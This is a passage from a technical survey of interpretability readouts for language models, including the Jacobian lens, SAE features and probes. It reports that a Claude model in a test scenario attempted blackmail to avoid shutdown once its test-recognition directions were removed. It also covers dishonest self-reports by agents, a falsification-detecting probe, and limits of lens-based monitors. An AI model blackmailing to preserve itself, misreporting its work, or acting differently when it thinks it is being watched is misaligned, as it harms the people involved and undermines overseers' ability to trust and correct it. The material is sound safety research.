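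Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the keys and attention matrices in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They worked mostly with GPT-2, a tied model, so one set of token vectors serves both sides of each product. Their examples include attention heads whose top token pairs concern gender, geography or parts of words, but they picked these by hand from 384 heads, so the examples are weak evidence about the rest. The exact algebra requires an inverse of the token matrix in several places, but they used the transpose because a vector's top few tokens under the inverse represented it poorly.

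Better evidence came from comparing two copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, trained from different random starting points. The copies' weights showed no intelligible correspondence when compared directly, as one would expect if coordinates are arbitrary. After the weights were projected onto the vocabulary, each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other. A harder test was to transfer states from one GPT-2 model to another through the vocabulary and have the second model classify film reviews. Three of eleven attempts succeeded, reaching about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

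### Gradients, and how words get into the weights

During training, the gradient shows how each weight should change to make the correct token more likely. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, observed that a weight matrix's gradient for a prompt of n tokens is a sum of only n products,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $x_i$ is what the matrix received at position i, and $\delta_i$ is the error signal passed back from above. For the first feed-forward matrix the vector of width d is $x_i$, and for the second it is $\delta_i$. A researcher therefore needs to read only n vectors, not thousands of rows.

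If we ignore normalisation, the error signal at the top of the model is a sum of token vectors. Each vector's coefficient is its token's probability, except that the correct token's coefficient is its probability minus one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 and the second is correct, the coefficients are 0.88, −0.88 and 0.01. Training subtracts the gradient, which pushes the weights towards the correct token's vector, so the researcher has to look at the lowest scores.

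Katz and colleagues computed the gradients for teaching GPT-2 to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", and read them as tokens. The lowest-scoring token was "Paris" in most layers, and "Macron" also appeared. In the top layer, this result follows from the mathematics. It extends to lower layers because residual connections pass the error signal down, though some of the readings there made little sense. They also edited the model without using the gradient, by adding the target token's output vector to a single feed-forward matrix. This worked about as well as established editing methods on the edited prompt, but carried over to paraphrases less well than the best of them.

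The result also helps explain why value vectors are readable. Each training step adds a little of the correct token's output vector to the second feed-forward matrix, so word directions accumulate in the weights, at least in later layers.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Most of this work has since moved from neurons to SAE features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A feature's direction d is its column in the SAE's decoder, the vector it contributes when active, and projecting it onto the vocabulary takes one matrix multiplication. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels made this way with the usual ones, which summarise the texts that activate a feature most. The projected tokens were generally better at identifying what a model writes when the feature is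 turned up but worse at predicting which texts activate it, so neither label is sufficient by itself. For example, one feature is active on news about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

For 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the two labels were similar for 41 and unrelated for 13. For the rest, one label broadened or completed the other. Projection can also label features that no text in a dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the projected tokens and a related method to write prompts for these "dead" features, and the prompts activated 62% of those trained on the residual stream.

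Another difficulty, described in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is that some tokens score high on many features and so reveal little about any one of them. One remedy is to choose tokens by how much they reveal about the particular feature rather than by raw score.

The share of features with readable tokens varies by layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted a feature as readable if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Google's Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features met these criteria, with a higher share in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last. The cutoffs are partly arbitrary, so the trends across layers are more informative than the percentages.

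Liu and Deng tested the labels by removing features while the model ran, and the results supported them. Removing a readable feature changed the score of its top token more than removing an unreadable one of matched size in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for readable features and 0.02 to 0.13 for unreadable ones.

The difference between the models comes from their token matrices. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so researchers can also use $W_U$ to read a feature that detects an input word. Llama 3.1 has separate input and output matrices. Liu and Deng can read its early features by comparing the input matrix with the features' encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active. Llama 3.1's early layers are therefore unreadable with $W_U$ partly because it is the wrong matrix for these features.

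A coherent label in an early layer can still mislead about a feature's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top tokens are all forms of "primary". Turning it up strongly makes the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary", because the feature records a word the model has read. By contrast, turning up a "hair" feature at layer 22 makes the model write about hair. Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the model mostly resembled the "primary" feature, and those in the last third mostly resembled the "hair" feature. In between, the projected tokens typically matched neither the input nor the output.

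Some features don't correspond to any words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that encode position in the text, and Liu and Deng point to features that affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. Such features can strongly affect the computation without raising the score of any recognisable token.

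## The Jacobian lens and whether word directions are special

Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answers eight. Swapping a "spider" direction inside the model for an "ant" direction changes the answer to six. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A swap like this can show that the model reasons with a direction, which a list of tokens cannot show. The directions in this experiment come from a corrected readout, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, and are not rows of $W_U$, so what the result implies about words depends on how that lens works.

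### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the state at layer l and position t, and lets the model run on. The final state at that position shifts slightly. So do the final states at later positions, because attention carries information forward. If δ is small enough, the shift at position t′ is proportional to it:

$$\Delta h_{t'}^{L} \approx \frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\,\delta$$

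The fraction is a *Jacobian*, a d-by-d matrix. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the earlier one.

A single text gives one such matrix for every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average them over all pairs in which t′ is equal to t or later, and then over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data:

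$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h^l)$$

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a *J-lens vector*, and every token has one at every layer. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the state. The lens needs no training, and with only ten texts it beats the logit lens and tuned lens at finding unspoken intermediate steps.

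The logit lens is the case where $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves a state unchanged. For a single position, the residual stream makes the connection easy to see:

$$\frac{\partial h_{t}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_t^{l}}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L}(a_t^k + f_t^k)$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity term $I$, which would be right if later layers added the same vector whatever the state contained. The J-lens also includes how those layers respond to the state, on average.

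Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no added vector $b_l$. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from $b_l$. This strengthens the doubt about reading early "guesses" from the tuned lens.

### Why average, and why look ahead

Averaging over texts separates a direction's usual effect from its effect in one context. In the question about webs, strengthening the "spider" direction raises the score of "eight", because the model is about to give a number of legs. Most other texts about spiders don't involve counting legs, and in those the same change mainly makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. Suppose the change raises "spider" by 1 logit in every text and "eight" by 3 logits in one text out of a hundred. The average effects are 1 and 0.03, so the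 lens returns "spider", whereas a Jacobian from the question about webs alone would return "eight".

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why the J-lens uses effects on later positions in a review invited by Anthropic and collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", several tokens before it has to predict that word. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so measuring effects only on that position would largely miss it, whereas measuring effects on the position of "of" would not. Nanda reads Anthropic's measurements as showing that later positions account for most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues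 describe the variants as fairly similar.

An Alibaba team tested this more directly in August in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They built several J-lenses for Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept made the top ten. On two-hop questions like the one about webs, the lens that averaged all the Jacobians scored 16.6. The score was 16.8 without the same-position Jacobians and 13.3 with only those, so the Jacobians for later positions mattered more on these questions. Over all six kinds of task, however, removing the same-position Jacobians lowered the score more than removing the later-position ones.

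A few pairs of positions dominate the average. Yan and colleagues found that the large Jacobians either link a position with itself or a near neighbour, or involve positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the largest fifth of the Jacobians raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the largest hundredth lowered it to 16.5.

They also prove a result that complicates the usual contrast between the J-lens and trained lenses. If later final states are a smooth function f of the state h, and h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

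$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit, so under these conditions the average Jacobian equals the slope of a linear regression that predicts future states from present ones. Yet Nanda attributes the J-lens's success to its difference from regression. Nanda argues that a regression, like the tuned lens, can pick up things that later layers have yet to work out, while a Jacobian captures only the effect of adding slightly more "basketball".

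Both can be right, because real states don't meet the conditions. The function $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope is $3h^2$, shows how much the Gaussian assumption matters. If h follows a standard Gaussian, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1. Later states also depend on the rest of the text, which a regression on h alone leaves out. Texts about spiders tend to contain "web" too, so the regression estimate for the "spider" state includes some of the effect of "web", while a Jacobian holds the other positions' inputs fixed. Yan and colleagues find that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states grow with distance from the output, and they give this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers.

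### Splitting a concept into two parts

J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the state space, so any state can be written as a weighted sum of them. To pick out the states that have a special relation to words, Gurnee and colleagues define *J-space* as the set of states that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with nonnegative weights.

The toy vectors cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and car (−1, 1) show how a state splits. If only one vector may be used, the closest J-space point to the state (2, 1) is (2, 0), which is twice the cat vector. This point is the state's J-space part and has 80% of its squared length. The remainder is (0, 1). If two vectors may be used, cat and dog together build the whole state, with no remainder. The split depends on the coordinates, as angles and recipes do. If the second axis is stretched by a factor of three, the closest point using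 one vector is a multiple of dog instead. The percentages below are therefore for the coordinates the model happens to use.

The first test concerns naming. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. They then swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby". If $V$ is the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the two words, the swap is

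$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the amounts c of the two vectors that best fit the state, and σ exchanges those amounts. A state with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" ends up with 0.5 and 3. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays as it was. The model answered "Rugby".

Other directions for the same concept might work just as well, so the researchers derived a concept vector without the lens. They recorded the model's internal state just before its reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part at equal strength.

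They ran a similar comparison on two-hop questions. They took the vector for the unspoken step, such as China, from other prompts that implied it through different clues. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of that vector's variance.

| Direction of the swap | Naming: target reaches the top five | Two-hop questions: target answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
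| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Using equal strengths in the naming test favours the J-space part, which is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in a related experiment by trying a range of strengths for each direction. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal state, added a concept while it read the prompt, and asked what it noticed. The J-space part produced nearly as many correct reports as the pure J-lens vectors, but the remainder produced few even at several times the strength.

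The remainder might work by leading later layers to write the concept back into J-space, so the control in the last row of the table fixes the relevant J-space amounts at their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder's effect then almost disappears. This is good evidence that J-space matters more, but somewhat weaker evidence that nothing else matters. The fixed amounts still encode the original concept, China, while the remainder encodes France. The control therefore shows that J-space has more influence when the two conflict, but doesn't establish what the remainder would do without that conflict.

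### Swapping an unspoken step

The naming test favors the J-lens because its vectors are, by definition, the directions that make the model output words. It is less obvious that the same directions should carry steps in a calculation that the model never outputs.

In 50 two-hop questions, swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative of the same kind made the matching answer rank first in 70% of cases on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A similar swap works on planned rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model was planning to rhyme with "fight" and about to write "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", its next word became "morning", so the direction affected a word that precedes the rhyme.

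Arithmetic gives perhaps the clearest case. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 returns 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Changing these quantities with vectors derived without the lens has an effect at about the same depths. On Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 makes the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 favours 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number leads to different answers depending on which step it replaces, so the swap does more than push the model to say a particular word. Replacing the inputs 4 and 17 does almost nothing, and the first addition seems to happen outside J-space.

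Swapping the animals works about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against the "spider" vector containing a little "eight", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. Nanda thinks the difference in depth also makes it unlikely, for Anthropic's models, that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a general Frenchness, so that changing one partly changes the other.

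Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether many different computations use the same direction. They swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in prompts about the capital, language and continent, and did the same for months, animals and number words. The correct answer for the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases and number-word swaps in none. Failures were most common where the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens readout. For number words, either the model does the arithmetic elsewhere or the directions it uses for small numbers don't match those of the number tokens.

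### What breaks when word directions go

A word can appear clearly in the Jacobian lens readout and still have no effect on the model's current task. When Sonnet 4.5 is given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author who wrote in that language, it picks Gabriel García Márquez. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state changes the answer to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model writes fluent Spanish despite the same swap, although "Spanish" appears in the lens for both tasks. A similar swap also left the model's choice of where to break a line unchanged.

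Gurnee and colleagues then removed J-space contents in bulk by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a band of middle layers. They spared the directions for any token among the ten most likely next words. Across fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding an answer in a given text. It scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets, and heavy deletion reduced its two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

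The authors conclude that J-space carries flexible reasoning and that routine processing doesn't need it. The two-hop and mathematics results fit this conclusion. Translation and sonnet-writing are harder to interpret because they require the model to produce many words, while most of the tasks it could still do have short answers or a few fixed options. Deleting word directions could damage the model's ability to write, rather than its reasoning. Sparing the directions for likely next words helps, but it doesn't protect a word the model will need five tokens later.

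### Amplification and copying

If many parts of the model use J-lens directions, its weights should reflect this, for example in how strongly the feed-forward networks respond to those directions. Gurnee and colleagues fed unit vectors into the next layer's network and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. For J-lens vectors, the output was about as large as for random directions in early layers, but roughly ten times as large in the middle of the model. For the directions that individual neurons write, it was about as large as for random directions throughout.

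Part of this follows from how the lens is made. A J-lens vector is a mixture of the rows of $J_l$, and those rows are largest along directions that later layers are sensitive to. Random mixtures of the same rows would be a fairer comparison than random directions, because later layers would also be sensitive to them even though they don't represent any token.

In the early part of the middle layers, some sparse autoencoder features get an even stronger response than the J-lens vectors. These are the 1% of features whose J-lens scores are most concentrated on a few tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses, and that features can come closer because they needn't correspond to single tokens. If so, token vectors are a convenient approximation to directions that don't themselves form a vocabulary.

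Attention heads provide a better-controlled test. The researchers looked for heads that strengthen J-lens vectors and copy them faithfully, so that "spider" at one position arrives as "spider" at another. As a control, they rotated the whole set of vectors at random, which preserves the angles between them. The best 1% of heads for the real vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones. Switching off the best heads for the real vectors changed the model's top next-word prediction at only 5% of positions, against 2% for random heads, but it cut the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 54% to 9%.

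Another experiment locates the boundary of this middle region without using the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input vector with a blend of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, the state was close to that of one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. J-lens readings also start to make sense at roughly this depth.

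### Why the directions should have anything to do with words

Nanda first explains why a model would give each concept a consistent direction. A model that solves (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to store the intermediate result, 7, somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route between layers. Many computations may produce or use the same concept, so a consistent direction is efficient, much as programmers agree on a common format for passing data. This step doesn't involve the vocabulary and would apply equally to a concept with no name.

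Nanda hypothesises that the link to output directions comes from training. The parts of the model that share a concept can use any direction for it, as long as they all use the same one. In any one text, training reinforces a fairly arbitrary direction, and over many texts these mostly cancel. But one common use of a concept is to say its name, which always pulls towards the same output vector, so the shared direction should drift that way over time. This agrees with the finding of Katz and colleagues that each training step adds a little of the correct token's output vector to the weights.

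Gurnee and colleagues give a broader version of this argument. A language model can only produce tokens, so an internal format close to the vocabulary needs little translation before use. Its inputs are tokens too, so words may be the simplest format for linking inputs to outputs. They predict that a language model able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart of this format.

Yan and colleagues instead describe the J-lens as an expectation over future readouts, dominated by nearby positions and a few influential ones. This explains why the lens returns words that are coming up or that matter for the passage as a whole, but not why the model would calculate with word directions, because a model that stored its intermediate steps in a wordless format would still have an average Jacobian.

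Gurnee and colleagues tested their explanation by training Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. When they then gave it tasks without interrupting it, its score for dishonest reports about its work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the J-lens directions of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, and the same deletion had no effect on the model without this training. Nanda finds the technique appealing but points out that several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

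Nanda's main reservation is that nothing about the lens is "canonical". A probe or a sparse autoencoder might find the same contents. The J-lens is practical because it favours concepts the model can put into words, which are probably the more important ones, and because it comes with labels. But concepts don't match tokens one to one. For example, many models split numbers into single digits but presumably still have a direction for twenty-two.

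Deleting a word direction also makes the model less likely to write the word, and this can be hard to separate from an effect on reasoning. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It normally recognised the scene as a test and never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda suggests that much of this may happen because the intervention stops the model from writing that the scene is a test, and what a model has already written influences what it does next. This objection applies much less to the arithmetic swaps, because the answer follows immediately and differs from the word swapped in.

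### Results on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using a J-lens made from 25 texts. Nanda says the core claims replicated, though the individual results are mixed. The lens showed intermediate steps in multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors, and swaps worked on the multilingual ones. Swaps in the naming test had a weak effect in the right direction. The division into layers was visible but less clear than in Sonnet 4.5. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda says the cause may be mistakes in the setup or a weaker model.

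The two-hop result is the most relevant to whether word directions carry reasoning. Swapping the unspoken intermediate step changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. We would expect this pattern if the directions for the step and the answer, such as France and Paris, shared a component related to Frenchness. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on such closely related pairs. Until someone tests harder questions on an open model, the best evidence for this kind of reasoning in J-space comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

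On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million), the J-lens ranked the model's own next-word prediction lower than the logit lens did, in a test on 60 texts. It was worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with the remaining layer practically a tie. It was also worse at predicting the words one to five places ahead. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to build the lens made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where states can be extreme, improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but this was still far worse than the logit lens.

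The next-word result is only limited evidence against the J-lens. On Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word, and through most of the model it does worse than the logit lens. Its advantage is on intermediate steps that don't appear in the model's output, which the GPT-2 test did not examine. GPT-2 is also unusually easy for the logit lens, so the J-lens had less to correct. The failure on words further ahead is harder to explain, since the lens averages over effects on later words. However, an average over all later positions in a text needn't be good at picking out the next five words.

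Model size may also matter. A small model that rarely computes intermediate steps without writing them out would gain little from a shared store of concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how J-space changes with scale. The J-lens recovers intermediate concepts in Qwen3-8B. Running the same two-hop questions and swaps on models between 355 million and 8 billion parameters would help separate the effect of size from that of the measure.

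## What single words leave out, and how other readouts compare

Swapping word directions can change a model's conclusions, but this doesn't show how much of a state those directions describe. To measure that, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reconstructed the states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from J-lens vectors, added one at a time, and from random directions added the same way. In the middle layers, after about 25 vectors in the median case, another J-lens vector improved the reconstruction no more than another random direction did. With that many vectors, J-space explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random directions explained.

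### What the 10% measures

Variance measures how much a quantity varies, which can be very different from how much depends on it. Suppose one coordinate of a state switches between 20 and −20, while 99 others switch between 1 and −1. The large coordinate has a variance of 400 and the others add up to 99, so it accounts for 80% of the total even though it records a single yes-or-no fact. Large models have outlier coordinates of roughly this relative size, and Elhage and colleagues trained models without them that performed just as well. The share also depends on the choice of coordinates. Halving the large coordinate and doubling the weights that read it leaves the computation unchanged but cuts the coordinate's share from 80% to 50%.

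A share of 10% is therefore compatible with J-space contributing substantially to the model's answers, as it does in the two-hop questions, but the other 90% may also matter.

The number 25 counts active vectors, and many of these can stand for one idea, such as "sea animals". When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already returned "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within a few items, nearly all 80 words of such a list had entered the top 25 in at least one middle layer, including words the model hadn't read yet. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one time, and only one or two in a single layer.

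### Keeping track of line length without numbers

The clearest example of useful content outside J-space is a character count. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue short passages with regular line breaks. To break its own lines in the right place, the model must track how long each line is. It broke them at about the right column, but in the passage they describe in detail, no number appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. They also swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, and the line break did not move.

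They then asked for the line length of the same passage. The model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same exchange now changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered F. Numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to output one, and the exchange changed the answer to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

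The exchange adds little to the evidence from the first task, because it can only move what is present along the number directions, and almost nothing was there. The stronger evidence is that the model broke lines correctly while the numbers were absent. The model seems to hold line length in some other form and convert it into number words when a question requires them. A monitor that relied on the lens would not detect the count in the first task, though the model was using it throughout.

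### Content that has no token

Some concepts have no single-token name. Sonnet's vocabulary has no token for "blackmail", so the lens returns "black", and "prompt injection" comes out as two words that the reader has to put together. Numbers have the same problem in models that split them into digits. At best, the lens would return 4 and 6 for forty-six, the same pair it would return for sixty-four.

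A list of words also has no grammar. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) points out that variations of a sentence produce roughly the same top concepts, which don't show who performed an action and who received it. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" could both yield "dog", "man" and "bite". A model that correctly answers "Who was bitten?" must distinguish these roles somewhere, whether in J-space or outside it.

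Grammatical and stylistic properties often have names, but a model can use a property without its name appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in British spelling and asked for the next word. The model wrote "colour", but the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the lens. The name did appear when they asked which dialect the passage was in. In another experiment, they trained a probe for past tense and removed its J-space part. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

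The opposite also happens. When researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens, but a probe for actual Python code barely responded. The word reflected what the model had been told to imagine, so a reader who took it as a description of the code would be wrong.

A list of separate words represents continuous quantities poorly. When the model was prompted to count silently to the end of a 40-character line, the readout gave "forty", "39", "41", "43", "fifty" and "thirty". The ranking can't show whether this spread reflects uncertainty about the count or a continuous representation of length, in which one direction scores on several neighbouring numbers.

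Sparse autoencoder features give a rough idea of how common wordless content is. Gurnee and colleagues scored each feature by how sharply it pointed to a few tokens. Excluding features that mainly trigger the next word, the share of the dictionary that passed their cutoff peaked at about 15%. Low-scoring features included one for the loop variable in code that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The lens's top tokens for these features were unrelated to their apparent meanings.

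### Adding phrases to the list

Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" gives the same result for "black hole" as for "hole black", so the sum can't distinguish the two phrases. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) propose Concept Lens, a method that obtains a vector for the whole phrase from the model itself.

It first picks tokens from the state's J-lens ranking as possible first words. For each token, the model receives the original prompt followed by that token and completes the phrase to produce candidates. For example, "black" may lead to "black hole" or "black coffee".

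To score a candidate C, the method places it in a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. It records the states at positions t in the sentence about Paris, subtracts their usual values $\mu_t$, and takes a weighted sum:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C)-\mu_t\big)$$

Since the sentence about Paris is always the same, any change in these states comes from the remembered concept. The researchers choose the weights $\alpha_t$ using 300 single-token words, which already have J-lens vectors. If $v_C$ comes from layer c and the state being read is at a different layer l, they look for a vector v at layer l with nearly the same effect on the output, so that $J_l v \approx J_c v_C$. The score measures how closely the direction of this effect matches the direction of the state's effect. The researchers rank phrases and single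 tokens together.

To test the vectors against a known answer, Gong and colleagues split 500 ordinary single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a vector from each pair of pieces. The closest J-lens vector was the original word's in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for simpler ways of combining the pieces.

They then wrote 2,400 factual prompts that each imply a phrase without stating it, such as a description of a black hole followed by a question about its boundary. On five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, the phrase appeared in the top ten an average of 36.6% of the time. A version built on the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers, reached 54.5%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the scoring step placed it in the top ten 80 to 99% of the time. So the main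 difficulty is generating the right phrase as a candidate. A fixed vocabulary avoids this problem by listing all its candidates in advance.

The step that proposes candidates sees the prompt, so a model could suggest "black hole" from the text alone. To control for this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced only the state with one from a paired prompt. The ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept. With the J-lens version, swapping one phrase's vector for another brought the other prompt's answer into the top ten and pushed the original answer out in 16 to 59% of trials, compared with about 1 to 2% for random directions.

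Results depend heavily on the wording of the prompts, though. In Qwen3-14B, the J-lens version found 31.5% of the phrases with the original prompts, but only 0.3 to 4.2% on a subset of the same items when the prompts were rewritten to ask for only the answer. Gong and colleagues suggest that the model may not form the intermediate concept reliably under the rewritten prompts, but the test can't distinguish this from the lens failing to detect a concept that is present.

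Gurnee and colleagues tried two other extensions. Their *template lens* covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the model's states just before the word, and corrected for how states usually vary. The template lens read four-token concepts about as well as one-token concepts, whereas the J-lens got much worse as concepts got longer. But the correction is essentially a linear regression, and like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, a larger template list of 38,400 entries included only 25.7% of the phrases, and 21.7% ranked in the top ten.

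Their *oracle lens* trains one model to propose short phrases, so it doesn't need a list, and another to turn phrases into vectors. It rewards the first model when a combination of the vectors rebuilds the state. At a point in the blackmail scenario where the J-lens shows only "black", the oracle lens returns "personal leverage over him". Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing the oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Calibrating Concept Lens takes about 0.1 hours if a J-lens already exists.

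### Readouts without a fixed word list

Several other methods do away with the vocabulary. They can express things that a ranked list of tokens can't, but each has its own way of going wrong:

| Readout | What it returns | Preparation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Ranked single tokens | One matrix per layer | Misses content with no token |
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen property | Labelled examples for every property | Detects information the model doesn't use |
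| SAE | Numbered features | Training a large dictionary, then describing its entries | Misleading descriptions, imperfect copies |
| Patchscopes | Free text | None | Familiar word associations replace the content |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Free text | Training two copies of the model | Fluent but false details |

A probe can test for a property that has no name in the vocabulary, but it can still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a probe to detect falsification by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, which means that a random case of falsification scored higher than a random honest one 97.9% of the time. However, when the alarm threshold was set to go off on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the cases. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. A monitor that reads millions of turns needs a very low false-alarm rate, so the AUROC is little evidence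 of whether the probe would be practical.

SAEs are better suited to finding things nobody thought to look for, but someone has to work out what each feature means and does. The vocabulary can help with this. Arad and colleagues amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and checked whether the feature's own top tokens became more probable. When they steered Gemma 2 9B using only features that passed this test, the score on a steering benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07, so even the selected features were a weak way to control the model.

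*Patchscopes* uses the model to describe its own state. A researcher takes a state from one run, inserts it into another prompt in place of a word to be explained, and lets the model continue. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes Patchscopes with the J-lens as a readout that needs no training. The output can be a whole phrase, but Gong and colleagues cite work showing that familiar associations can override the inserted information. For example, a state that represents a blue banana might be described as "yellow". Patchscopes also supplies no direction for the phrase it produces, so researchers must find one separately to test the phrase with a swap.

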